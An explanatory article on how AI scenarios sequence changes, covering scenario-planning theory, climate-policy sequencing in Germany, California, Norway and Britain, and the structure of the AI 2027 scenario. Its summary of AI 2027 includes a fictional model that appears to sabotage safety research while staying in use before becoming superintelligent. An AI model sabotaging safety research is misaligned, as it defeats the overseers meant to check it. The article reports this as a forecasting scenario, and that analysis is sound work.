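# How AI Scenarios Order Political, Economic and Technological Change

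## What does it mean to order changes in an AI scenario?

An AI scenario is a dated, causally connected account of one possible future in which artificial intelligence changes a great deal. Some scenarios cover two or three years and others decades. They include very different changes, such as a company training a stronger model, a parliament passing a law, two states signing a treaty, an occupation shrinking, or a government starting to pay people an income that no longer depends on work. A step is one such change, if somebody could date it and check whether it happened. The scenario's writer has to put the steps in some order and have a reason for it.

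The word "scenario" came into planning from film. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation (an American research organisation), took it up after Hollywood had replaced it with "screenplay". He reportedly liked it because it suggested a story more than a forecast (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018, *Defining scenario*). Order is already essential in Kahn's definition, which appears in the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. He defines a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a situation the analyst has in mind. The sequence includes branch points, where a critical choice could send events down a different path.

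Later usage of "scenario" is looser. Spaniol and Rowland collected 77 published definitions and found the word "future" in 53 of them. "Possible", "plausible" and "story" were also among the most common terms. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) points out that people use the word both for descriptions of a future state and for descriptions of a development, and only a development has an order. For example, a description of 2035 with a treaty in force and few people in work doesn't show whether the treaty or the unemployment came first, and the two histories might call for quite different policies today.

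### Predictive, prescriptive and exploratory scenarios

Börjeson and colleagues sort scenarios by the question their users want answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how someone can reach a specific target. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) still uses this division as background to its review of 59 computing papers that build scenarios, 21 of them mainly about AI.

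A predictive scenario is meant to show what its writers think is likely to happen. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) states that its goal is predictive accuracy and that it does not recommend the events it describes. A prescriptive scenario, which many academics call "normative", is meant to show how a recommended course of action could succeed. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, also published a prescriptive scenario, *AI 2040*. Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced it on 9 July as a proposal to slow AI development.

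A single chain of events can contain both recommendations and predictions. In *AI 2040*, the decision to adopt the plan is a recommendation, but the AI Futures Project describes the effects of adopting it as predictions. The group also calls the plan plausible enough to aim for, which is a weak claim about likelihood.

Exploratory scenarios describe what can happen. Their writers usually produce several at once and do not say which is most likely. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, contains five. The office built them by combining six uncertainties in different ways, including how capable AI becomes, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces and how far nations cooperate. It does not estimate how likely each scenario is.

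The best-known defence of this reticence comes from the University of Oxford. In *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues (2017) argue that nobody can assign precise probabilities to scenarios in turbulent conditions, so planners should ask whether a scenario is plausible, meaning neither too improbable nor too familiar. This test still requires some judgement of probability, since it excludes scenarios that are too improbable. Such scenarios can still influence decisions. Managers at the engine maker Rolls-Royce wrote three for the year 2040, and the company then rejected investment proposals that failed to take all three into account.

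Exploratory work can involve ordering too. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe a workshop at the British insurer Unum Limited where groups received cards with opposing claims, for example that AI creates high-skilled jobs or that it displaces workers on a large scale. Each group had to map a sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given set of outcomes by 2040, but was not asked whether that sequence was the most likely.

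Which objections apply to a scenario depends on whether it is predictive, prescriptive or exploratory. If a predictive scenario puts a treaty before mass unemployment and the treaty comes after, the scenario got the order wrong. The same outcome is a much weaker objection to a prescriptive scenario, because its writers may never have expected governments to take their advice. A stronger objection would be to show that the treaty could not have worked at that point even if both governments had wanted it. An exploratory scenario fails if its events are inconsistent with each other or too far-fetched to be useful.

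### Why the order matters

Almost every AI scenario uses three terms, often for the steps on which the rest of the scenario depends. Compute is the hardware and processing that developers use to train and run AI systems. Automation of AI research is the point at which AI systems can do the work of improving AI with little or no human labour. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), explains that the automation of research gets so much attention because AI that improves AI could create a feedback loop and shorten the time to all later developments.

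That possibility makes some orders much worse than others. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029 to prevent a reckless race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. If superintelligence came first, the list of events would be the same, but the agreement would come after the race was over.

Climate policy is a less exotic example, and it has a track record. Economists tend to favour a carbon price that rises over time, but *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) observes that pricing spreads slowly in practice because it runs into barriers. A barrier is anything that stands in the way of a step: cost, opposition, missing technology, missing institutions or distrust. A government that insists on the best policy first may therefore get no policy at all. The paper proposes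 starting with policies that cost more than necessary for the emissions they save, and using them to clear the way for stricter and cheaper ones later.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Overcoming barriers for climate policy* reports that in Germany and California earlier short-term measures reduced the barriers to more ambitious ones, though Michael Pahle, who led the study, warns that the effect is not automatic. Starting with what is politically easy can also go wrong. *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) lists lock-in, meaning that an early choice becomes hard to undo, among the dangers, and presents combining and sequencing policies as the way to avoid dead ends. This evidence doesn't show that AI policy works the same way, but it does show that which policies to adopt and in which order to adopt them are separate questions.

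### Four links between steps

Placing one step before another in a scenario usually implies that the earlier step affects the later one, not just that it happens first. A simple way to identify the implied effect is to remove the earlier step and ask whether, and how, the later one would still happen.

An earlier step is a prerequisite if the later step cannot happen without it, or is very unlikely to. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain needs its new data centres running before it can train a much larger model. Meeting a prerequisite doesn't guarantee the later step, because the company could finish the data centres and then run out of money.

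Often the later step could still happen without the earlier one but would be harder to bring about. The earlier step is then a barrier-lowering step. Subsidies for electric cars are an example. According to *Step by Step* (2024), a post on the environmental-law blog Legal Planet, they enlarge the market, which helps the technology develop and makes later climate policy politically easier. Stricter rules on petrol cars could be introduced without the subsidies, but would presumably meet more resistance.

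A trigger is an event that sets off a step whose prerequisites are already in place. Midway through *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model (the numbers, learned in training, that define the model). The theft prompts the White House to add military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. It could have done so earlier, but shortly before the theft it had settled for some extra security requirements in a contract.

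A blocking step makes a later step harder or impossible. Before the theft in the same story, Chinese leaders consider whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one. If they wait, OpenBrain may upgrade its security so much that they can no longer break in. An upgrade that came first would prevent both the theft and the White House response to it.

To state the distinctions a little more exactly, let A be the earlier step, B the later one, and P(B | A) the probability of B given that A has happened.

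- If A is a prerequisite for B, P(B | not A) is zero or close to it.
- If A lowers a barrier to B, P(B | A) is higher than P(B | not A), but B has a real chance either way.
- If A blocks B, P(B | A) is lower than P(B | not A).
- If A triggers B, the main change is in timing: B becomes much more likely in the following weeks or months, even if it would probably have happened eventually.

These inequalities describe how a causal link would appear, but they do not prove that one exists. For example, public alarm might produce both a research budget and a treaty. Treaties would then be more common where budgets had come first, even if the budgets did nothing to bring them about. The scenario writer still needs to explain how one change leads to the other.

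The link between two changes can also shift over time. Legal Planet notes that electric cars are expensive in their early years, so the subsidies go mostly to buyers with higher incomes while taxpayers in general bear the cost. As the scheme grows, this unfairness makes it harder to defend, and policymakers may have to change it, perhaps by limiting the subsidy to people below a certain income. A policy that lowers a barrier at first can therefore raise one as it expands. For this reason, a scenario needs to specify when a step happens and how long it lasts, as well as what it follows.

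### Changes that overlap

Most changes in an AI scenario are gradual, unlike the signing of a treaty, which takes a moment. Models improve, firms adopt them, jobs change and voters grow worried over the same years, but at different speeds. Ordering these changes means saying when each one passes some threshold, and that order may be quite different from the order in which they began.

Sarma and colleagues separate three thresholds that forecasters often treat as one. First, an AI capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, it becomes part of widely used products and workflows. Later still, it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security. An AI researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because the researcher is predicting the first threshold and the economist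 is predicting the third.

It is unclear how long the gaps will last. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues cite both examples and conclude that planners should not assume the historical gaps will hold for AI, particularly since capable systems might help with their own deployment. The comparison is a bit uneven, though, because it sets a delay in productivity gains against a count of users, and rapid adoption is weak evidence that productivity will rise quickly.

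The Government Office for Science faced the same difficulty when it revised its scenarios. It had treated job losses as part of adoption in its earlier set, but in the 2026 set it made labour displacement a separate uncertainty to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how AI affects their jobs.

The order of two changes can reverse depending on the threshold for saying that each has happened. Suppose a scenario puts "AI replaces office workers" before "government reforms unemployment insurance". If the first means that one large firm has cut its staff, it may well precede the reform. If it means a visible rise in national unemployment, the reform could come first, because the government might pass it in anticipation. Neither threshold is the correct one, but a writer needs to pick one to make a real claim about order.

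### A four-step example

Suppose that a scenario contains four steps: public pressure for regulation, a research programme on verification, working verification technology, and an agreement between rival states to limit AI development. Verification means the technical and human means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Each step needs a threshold, and these would do:

| Step | Threshold |
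|---|---|
| Public pressure for regulation | Polls show a lasting majority for binding limits on AI |
| Research programme on verification | A government has funded the work and researchers have begun it |
| Working verification technology | Inspectors find a deliberately hidden AI training run in a trial that both states observe |
| Agreement between rival states | Both governments have signed |

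The table shows the obvious order, but some of its links are stronger than others. Public pressure makes spending on the research programme easier to justify, but a government could fund the research quietly without any public demand. Research is closer to a prerequisite for the technology, since somebody has to do it whether or not a government pays.

Whether the technology is a prerequisite for the agreement is much more doubtful. It is one if neither state will accept limits it cannot check and no existing method of checking is good enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about *AI 2040*, suggests that existing methods could check a good deal. Auditors would check that factories sent new chips only to licensed customers. Officials would trace existing chips through sales records and the size of the data centres that house them. The post gives the AI Futures Project's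 estimate that this would locate 98.5% of them. If that is right, new technology might only lower a barrier to the agreement. But inspectors cannot learn what a chip is computing just from its location, so the answer depends on what the agreement forbids.

The other two links can occur in the same scenario. A serious AI accident could trigger the agreement if the inspection equipment already worked and the two governments were already talking. A few years earlier, the same accident might lead to speeches but no agreement. Public pressure could also block the agreement, for instance by leading to a law against sharing any technical information with the rival state, which would rule out the joint trial.

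The steps also overlap. Suppose the research programme starts in 2027 and takes six years to produce equipment that both sides trust, while negotiations start in 2030 and take two. The treaty text is then ready in 2032, a year before the equipment, even though the research began three years earlier. If the equipment is a prerequisite, the governments have to wait until 2033 to sign. If it only lowers a barrier, they could sign in 2032 and rely on human inspectors until the equipment is ready.

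They could even sign the agreement first and use it to fund the research. That would move the last step in the table ahead of the two before it, and it would work only if both states were willing to commit before either could fully check on the other.

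## How can one change make the next one easier?

Most research on steps that lower the barriers to later ones concerns climate policy and the welfare state, because governments in those fields have had decades to take an early step and see what followed. Researchers call the deliberate use of such steps policy sequencing. Policy feedback is the broader idea that a policy, once in force, changes the politics around it, whether or not anyone planned that.

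Pahle and colleagues sort the barriers to strict climate policy into at least four classes: cost, the distribution of gains and losses, institutions, and free-riding, which is the worry that one country will pay for emission cuts while others enjoy the benefits. Each barrier caps how strict a policy can be, and in their model the lowest cap sets the limit. Suppose a government could afford a carbon price of €80 a tonne, its officials could administer one of €60, and industry would tolerate no more than €20. The price would be €20. Cheaper technology that raised the affordable price to €120 would not change that. Weaker opposition from industry would let the price rise, but only to €60, because there would be too few competent officials to administer a higher one. An early step can therefore lower one barrier and still achieve nothing for years, because another barrier is holding policy back.

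In practice, lowering one barrier can raise another. A carbon price, for instance, keeps down the cost of cutting emissions but makes energy visibly more expensive, so a government can lose the support it needs to go further.

### Cheaper technology and new supporters

Producers usually get better at making something the more of it they make, which lowers its cost. Sharpe and Lenton (2021), in *Upward-scaling tipping cascades to meet climate goals*, estimate that each doubling of global deployment cuts the cost of solar power by 28% and of wind power by 15%. If the starting cost is C and the fall per doubling is r, the cost after n doublings is C(1 − r)ⁿ. At solar's 28%, six doublings cut the cost by about 86%.

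Early doublings also require fewer additional units. Going from one unit to two takes one more unit, while going from 32 to 64 takes 32 more. A fairly small early market can therefore reduce costs a lot, which is the main economic argument for subsidising a technology while it is still expensive.

The same subsidy can also change who supports climate policy. Climate policy normally concentrates its costs on a few industries and spreads its benefits across the whole world and future generations, so those who lose from it organise more easily than those who gain. A subsidy gives some groups a concentrated benefit to defend. Meckling and colleagues observe that most green industrial policies came before direct carbon pricing, and that in California and the European Union these policies built up business groups with an interest in decarbonisation. This may lead to what the political scientist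 Nina Kelsey termed a "green spiral". As Legal Planet describes it, a growing clean-energy industry increases support for ambitious climate policy, which makes the industry grow further.

In 2010, a California ballot initiative threatened to undo most of the state's climate regulation. Utilities and renewable energy companies that had adapted to decades of earlier policy joined the opposition, and the initiative failed. This is good evidence that supporters can protect an existing policy. Passing a stricter one is harder, and the same companies may not want it.

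### Skills, veto points and other governments

A government also needs people who know how to run a policy. Germany founded its environment ministry in 1986, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, mainly to deal with nuclear safety, and it had little experience of energy policy. In 1991 the ministry took responsibility for an early law supporting renewable electricity. Pahle and colleagues trace the design of the much more important law of 2000 to the expertise staff gained by working on the earlier law.

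Sometimes a government can bypass an institutional barrier without lowering it. A European carbon tax would have required every member state's consent, which was a decisive reason the EU set up emissions trading instead. The unanimity rule still applied to the next proposed tax.

Free-riding is harder for a single government to reduce, though a government that acts early can change what its neighbours do. American federal law lets California request permission to set stricter vehicle standards than the national ones, and other states may then adopt California's. Repeated rounds of this have made the federal standards stricter. Even conflicting state rules can help, because they hamper trade and give the national government a reason to set a common rule, although that rule need not be as strict as the strictest state's. Falling costs also help, because a country that can buy cheap solar panels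 loses less by cutting its emissions, whatever other countries do.

### Crises and plans already prepared

Skills and supporters take years to build, but public attention can shift in a day. In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon published the standard account of what happens after such a shift. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces his account to an older "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision exist separately and combine unpredictably.

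Kingdon described three streams. The problem stream contains conditions that people think government should do something about, the policy stream contains proposals that specialists are working on, and the politics stream includes elections and the public mood. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that policy windows occasionally open, giving an often brief opportunity to join the streams.

On this account, governments do not first notice a problem, then look for answers and then choose one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2013) point out in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention can lurch to a new problem without any dramatic change in policy, because policymakers must also be willing and able to solve it. An advocate therefore needs a solution ready when the opportunity comes (Cairney 2017). If a disaster in March triggers a detailed law in June in a scenario, then a draft of most of that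 law, written before March, is close to a prerequisite.

Kingdon's framework explains past policy changes better than it predicts new ones. Cairney thinks its flexible concepts explain both its popularity and its weakness, and that most scholars apply it superficially. After a law has passed, it is easy to identify a policy window that made it possible. But many accidents and scandals lead to no law, so a scenario writer who relies on a crisis should explain why that crisis would lead to one.

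### German solar power, 1991–2017

The German case is useful because the numbers are public and the early step was deliberate. The dates and figures below come from Pahle and colleagues.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1991 | A first law supports renewable electricity |
| 2000 | The Renewable Energy Sources Act begins; solar power needs support of about €500 per megawatt-hour |
| Early 2000s | Target for renewables: 20% of electricity by 2020 |
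| Late 2000s | The 2020 target rises to 30% |
| 2011 | The *Energiewende* ("energy transition") package aims for at least 80% by 2050 |
| 2012–13 | The surcharge on electricity bills that pays for the scheme jumps from €35.9 to €52.7 per megawatt-hour |
| 2014 | A reform makes the scheme cheaper, with auctions to set support levels from 2017 |

The act of 2000 guaranteed producers a long-term fixed price, a grid connection and a buyer for everything they generated. It did not limit how much they could build. Lawmakers made reducing technology costs an explicit goal of the act.

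Costs did fall, and by 2017 large solar installations in Germany needed roughly €70 per megawatt-hour. (Pahle and colleagues print €7, but the German auctions they cite had results of around 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is €70 per megawatt-hour.) Six doublings, each cutting costs by 28%, would produce about the same fall from €500 to €70.

To show that the early policy caused the later ones, Pahle and colleagues would want evidence that a barrier existed, an explanation of exactly how the early policy helped overcome it, and evidence that the stricter policy came about as a result. The barrier clearly existed, because no country could have drawn much of its electricity from a source that needed €500 per megawatt-hour.

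It is less clear how much Germany did to lower the cost, because panels trade on a world market. Pahle and colleagues accept that by 2017 global markets were driving most of the fall in costs. In the United States, the installed price of large solar plants dropped by almost 60% between 2007–09 and 2015. Perhaps German customers paid for the expensive early learning, and everybody else benefited. If they were responsible for the first three of the six doublings, they took the cost from €500 to about €187, and buyers elsewhere did the rest. But that split is only illustrative, and a different one would give Germany much more or much less of the credit.

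The link from cheap panels to the 2011 package is the hardest to establish, since several other things could explain the package:

- A new government had come into office in 1998 with plans to expand renewables. In 2002 its environment minister won control of the subject from the economics ministry, which had mainly promoted established industries.
- In 2007 Germany used its presidency of the EU to push for stronger climate goals, and the European Commission proposed that renewables should supply 20% of the EU's energy by 2020. Pahle and colleagues call international progress "arguably an essential factor" in the 2011 decision.
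- The Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan happened in March 2011, a few months before the package passed, and turned the German government against nuclear power.

These explanations are compatible with the one about costs. Fukushima could explain why Germany acted in 2011, while falling prices help explain why a plan built on renewables was available and credible. Pahle and colleagues judge that cheaper technology was "very likely an essential requirement" for the package, which seems about right. Even if the early step was needed, it may not have been enough without the accident, the ministry or the EU.

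California also began with a target of 20% and raised it, to 33% and then to 50% by 2030, but it required utilities to get a set share of their power from renewables instead of guaranteeing a price. So the German type of subsidy was probably not essential for targets to rise. But California had an early policy of its own, so the comparison cannot show whether a place without one would have raised its targets once panels were cheap.

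The act also built political support by directing money to manufacturers and investors outside the big utilities, which had resisted renewables. The wider coalition behind the act remained strong even after German solar manufacturers went into steep decline. But the act's success created a new barrier, because so many people installed expensive early panels that the surcharge jumped and the public complained. The government responded with the 2014 reform, and by 2016 it had at least partly exempted from the surcharge more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity. Without these changes, the policy might have become too expensive to continue.

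### Why early steps can spread

The same change may matter a great deal early on and hardly at all later. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates this with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Drawing red first raises the chance of red on the next draw from 50% to about 67%. If the urn already holds fifty of each colour, drawing red raises the chance only to about 50.5%. The final mixture could be almost anything, but in each trial the proportions settle down, and the early draws have the most influence on where they settle.

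Each move in one direction on a technology or policy can make the next move in that direction more attractive and a change of direction harder. But Pierson allows that an early event may instead provoke a reaction against it. Because the direction of change matters as well as the position at any one date, Pierson argues in *Not Just What, but When* (2000) for studying politics as a moving picture and not as a snapshot. A group that has organised 40% of its potential members is in a very different position if that share has risen from 10% than if it has fallen from 100%.

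Sharpe and Lenton apply similar reasoning to thresholds. At a tipping point, a small push produces a disproportionately large change. In an upward-scaling tipping cascade, crossing one tipping point makes crossing another at a larger scale more likely, though not necessarily inevitable.

Their example from transport is Norway, where taxes make most electric cars cheaper to buy than similar petrol cars. By 2021 more than half of new cars sold there were electric, over ten times the share in almost any other country. A Norwegian government could still have reversed this by removing the tax advantage. But every electric car sold adds to battery production, which lowers costs everywhere and helps electric cars become cheaper than petrol cars without government support. Once they are, even governments with no interest in the climate would have reason to support them. Cheaper batteries would also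 make electric lorries more competitive and help power companies store wind and solar energy.

A cascade can also shrink an industry, as happened with coal power in Britain. From April 2015 British power stations paid a carbon tax of £18 a tonne on top of the European carbon price. Between late 2015 and 2018 the total was high enough to make gas cheaper than coal. Coal plants then ran for fewer hours, lost money and closed, and coal use fell by about 75% in roughly five years. Owners demolished the plants, so they could not simply reopen if gas prices later rose. In 2017 the British government launched an international alliance to phase out coal power. Sharpe and Lenton suggest the alliance could make investors elsewhere more wary of new coal plants.

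The evidence gets thinner as this cascade gets larger. Fuel prices explain the switch from coal to gas almost mechanically. Lost revenue explains the closures well, although renewables and air-quality rules had already been cutting into coal's profits. Sharpe and Lenton say only that success at home "arguably" gave ministers the confidence to launch the alliance, and the effect on investors abroad was still mostly a hope. Sharpe was also working in the Cabinet Office unit preparing Britain's 2021 climate summit, which is a reason for some caution about how much the British example achieved. Norway had many other policies favouring electric cars, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of the price threshold there.

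Sharpe and Lenton identified both tipping points in hindsight. To find future ones, they suggest looking for the point when a clean technology will become cheaper than its dirty competitor. That is sensible advice for anything with a price, but it is less clear what the equivalent would be for a treaty.

### When an early step makes the next one harder

The urn process does not favour the better colour. Pierson warns that people may likewise end up locked into an arrangement that benefits them less in the long run than an alternative they did not choose at the start. Patashnik notes in *Limiting Policy Backlash* that policies also sometimes generate their own opposition.

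A policy can face growing opposition when it threatens important groups with losses they had not foreseen. European support for biofuels began with a broad coalition of farmers, fuel producers and environmental groups. As the effects on land use and food prices became clearer, some supporters turned against the policy, and the EU scaled it back without abolishing it. In the United States, fossil fuel companies and electric utilities stepped up their campaigns against state clean-energy laws after they realised how much those laws might cost them. Politicians can make such losses more damaging to a policy, since voters tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains. A policy's failures may also prompt people to take seriously alternatives that they would previously have ignored.

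Political scientists call this self-undermining feedback, and it can operate alongside self-reinforcing feedback. Weaver (2010) argues in *Paths and Forks or Chutes and Ladders* that the chances of replacing one policy regime with another depend largely on the balance between these two kinds of feedback, and on whether small reforms can patch up the existing regime. The 2014 reform kept Germany's renewable energy law going, but a patch can also keep a weak rule in place and make it harder to adopt a stricter one later.

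Weak rules often survive because someone has come to depend on them. A government that imposes strict standards on new power stations but exempts old ones will find the exemption hard to withdraw. In Germany, Pahle and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that the renewable energy coalition opposes replacing its subsidies with a stricter carbon price, because the change would threaten its business model. If so, Germany's solar programme made higher renewable targets easier to adopt and serious carbon pricing harder. Whether the programme was a good first step depends on which of these the government wanted next.

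This kind of lock-in is a risk but is not inevitable. European power companies, for example, at first received their emission permits free but later had to buy them at auction. Governments can also build the next step into the current policy, such as by giving a subsidy an expiry date. Researchers recommended in a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that the closure of some German coal plants be linked to a higher carbon price in the following decade, so that the closures would have a lasting effect on total emissions.

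An early step may also reduce support for a later one, even if the early step can be well worth taking. In the United States, Medicare and Medicaid provided health cover for elderly and poor people, two of the groups that private insurance served worst. By solving the most urgent part of the problem, the programmes weakened the pressure for universal cover. Supporters had expected Medicare to expand to everyone, but insurance companies fought attempts to extend it because they would have lost customers.

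### A test for a barrier-lowering link

Anyone who claims that one step will make another easier should be able to say which barrier it lowers, for whom, by how much and for how long. In the solar case, the barrier was the cost of solar electricity. It fell by about 86% for panel buyers worldwide, and it is unlikely to rise again because, when a subsidy ends, manufacturers still know how to make panels. It is uncertain how much of that fall to credit to Germany.

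One claim is that a disclosure law for AI would make licensing easier to introduce. The law would require companies to report their safety tests and serious incidents to a government agency. Licensing would go further by requiring companies to get the agency's permission before releasing their most powerful models.

Disclosure would most plausibly make licensing easier by building the government's expertise. An agency that has never seen a safety test cannot sensibly decide whether a model passes one, and reading companies' reports would give its staff some practice, much as the 1991 law did for the German environment ministry. Disclosure does much less to reduce opposition from companies that don't want to ask permission. If that opposition limits the government more than lack of expertise does, a more competent agency will not bring licensing any closer for the time being.

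The law would make licensing easier for the agency and perhaps for legislators, who would have a working institution to build on. A large company that already tests its models and files reports might find a licence only a modest extra burden. A small company, or one that lets anybody download its models, might still find it prohibitive. The law could therefore split the industry. Such a split might help the supporters of licensing, or it might leave them facing a smaller but more determined opposition.

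How much easier the next change becomes depends on what companies have to hand over. The agency would learn very little from short summaries in the companies' own words, and a lot more from full test results if it also had the staff and computing power to repeat some of the tests. One could measure the difference by how many models the agency could assess competently in a year. If it could manage five and licensing would require thirty, it would still lack most of the capacity it needs.

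An agency's expertise in testing AI models probably won't make later changes easier for very long without continued effort. Knowledge of how to test one generation of models may be out of date within a year or two, and companies can hire away the people who have it. The agency needs a budget every year to maintain its expertise, whereas solar panels stayed cheap without anyone having to keep them that way.

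Even if all four answers are favourable, disclosure could still make licensing less likely. Legislators might decide that they had dealt with the problem, and companies could cite their reports as proof that nothing more was necessary. But if the reports revealed a serious incident, an agency that already knew how to assess models could offer a licensing plan while the public was still paying attention. The terms of the original bargain matter a good deal. If companies accepted disclosure only in return for a promise of no further rules for five years, the law would block licensing for those five years, however much the agency learned.

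## How do scenario writers work forward from the present?

Writers who work forward start from today, decide what happens in the next few months, and then ask what that would lead to. *AI 2027* is the main example among AI scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had already used the method in his 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like".

In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo recalls that the post grew out of a writing workshop at AI Impacts, a small think tank that tries to forecast AI. Many participants wrote fiction, such as a day in somebody's life in 2035, but Kokotajlo wrote a dated timeline that began in the present. He says that going year by year led him to consequences he would otherwise have missed. For example, once everyone was talking to chatbots, people would ask about the chatbots' feelings. Companies might then train chatbots to give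 bland official answers, and customers might demand more personality.

More than a year before ChatGPT, the post predicted $100 million training runs and American export controls on AI chips. Its dates were less accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the post put the export controls in mid-2024 and AI's first win over humans at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, still judges the post very favourably, though he also worked on *AI 2027*.

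### Writing, discarding and writing again

Kokotajlo and his co-writers wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they discarded that draft and started over. More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of AI governance experts and dozens of technical experts. Kokotajlo estimates that the project took five people more than half a year of full-time work.

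Starting again makes sense because each period depends on the ones before it. If the writers change their minds about 2025, a small correction to 2027 may not be enough. But redoing the work is expensive, and this affected the result. Eli Lifland, one of the co-writers, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team could adjust its computing figures easily, whereas moving the arrival of advanced AI by a year would have meant rewriting much of the story. The team therefore made few such changes, even though its detailed forecasts of those dates came late in the project. (2027 was the year the team thought most likely, not its median.)

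Some parts of the order also had much better support than others. The team estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from one AI research milestone to the next, then shortened the gap to allow for help from AI. For politics, it mostly asked people in Washington what they expected and picked a best guess. An early draft assumed that SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, would become law. It didn't, and the published scenario assumes practically no meaningful regulation.

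### Four hours in April 2027

When the writers reached 2027, they paused to run tabletop exercises, games in which people play governments, companies and other actors and decide turn by turn what each does. About 25 of these exercises informed the scenario. The team considered writing up one game as the story, but instead wrote an original story that borrowed ideas from the games.

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. It starts at April 2027 in the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the coding the best human engineers do, but faster and more cheaply. China has stolen the model and is running it, and research is speeding up on both sides. The players decide what happens next. Most games end with superintelligence. There are always cyberattacks, sometimes an invasion of Taiwan, and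 in a few cases a third world war.

One game produced an order of events that the writers had not considered. Some players asked their AI systems to design a reliable lie detector. This made a treaty between the United States and China much easier, because each side could regularly ask the other's leaders whether they knew of any violation. But the president also used the device to test officials' loyalty. Many failed, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

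The games are more useful as a source of ideas like this than as evidence about the order of events. Every game begins after the superhuman coder and the theft, so the results can't show that those steps would come before serious government intervention. The AI Futures Project defends this starting point separately. It argues that major government intervention is unlikely before AI can automate research engineering, and that no company's security is likely to prevent theft by China in the near future. The games are also limited because a person playing a president doesn't have to face voters or generals afterward.

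### Capability first, politics second

The table gives the main steps of *AI 2027* up to the end of 2028, following the ending in which the race continues.

| Date in the scenario | What AI can do | How people respond |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Coding agents make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster | China pools its AI research and builds a giant data centre; junior programmers struggle to find work |
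| January–February 2027 | A new model triples the pace | China steals the model; the White House tightens its hold on OpenBrain |
| March–July 2027 | AI takes over coding, and by June the pace is ten times normal | Trailing American companies call for regulation, too late |
| August–September 2027 | AI surpasses every human at AI research | Officials study an arms control treaty but prefer to extend the American lead |
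| October 2027 | The newest model appears to be sabotaging safety research | A leak causes public outrage; a joint committee of officials and executives votes on whether to keep using the model |
| November–December 2027 | AI becomes superintelligent | The President turns down China's offer of a treaty |
| 2028 | AI designs and manages factories | The economy is transformed and people lose their jobs |

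Capability advances fastest because AI does a growing share of the research that improves it. The scenario measures the resulting speedup with a multiplier. At 1.5, a week of algorithmic research with AI achieves what would take a week and a half without it. The multiplier does not apply to the supply of computing hardware, which accounts for about half of normal progress. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up total progress by a factor of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5, which the scenario rounds to about 5.

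Governments mostly respond to what has already happened, as the White House does after the theft. British officials don't even know about the model that takes over coding, because their agreement with OpenBrain covers only models the company releases to outsiders.

Secrecy also explains why the economy changes so late. OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research, so they cannot replace workers elsewhere. In May 2027 this somewhat reassures the President's advisers, because it gives them time before any serious job losses. OpenBrain releases a cheaper model in July, but the large economic changes come in 2028, after superintelligence. If the company had sold each model as soon as it was ready, mass unemployment might have come before research was fully automated, giving voters a reason to object earlier.

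In *AI 2027*, politics affects capability in one important way. By October, China is only two months behind, largely because of the model it stole in February, and OpenBrain's leaders argue that any pause would give up the American lead. The committee votes 6–4 to continue. The theft therefore makes a slowdown less likely, in addition to triggering government involvement.

At least one political step came sooner in reality than in the scenario, where the Department of Defense begins scaling up its direct contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies by mid-2025. This doesn't refute the general pattern, but it suggests that governments may not always wait for the breakthrough that a writer has chosen as the trigger.

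The writers finished the race ending first and then wrote another in which the committee votes to slow down. A note to *AI 2027* explains that this was harder because they now had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. Lifland says they tried for some time to write a longer pause, in case two or three months were not enough to make the AI safe, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. Because the writers knew roughly where the second ending had to finish, they were not purely working forward.

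### Two variables and ten endings

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, develops five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios are built from two main variables: whether AI-automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates or several compete.

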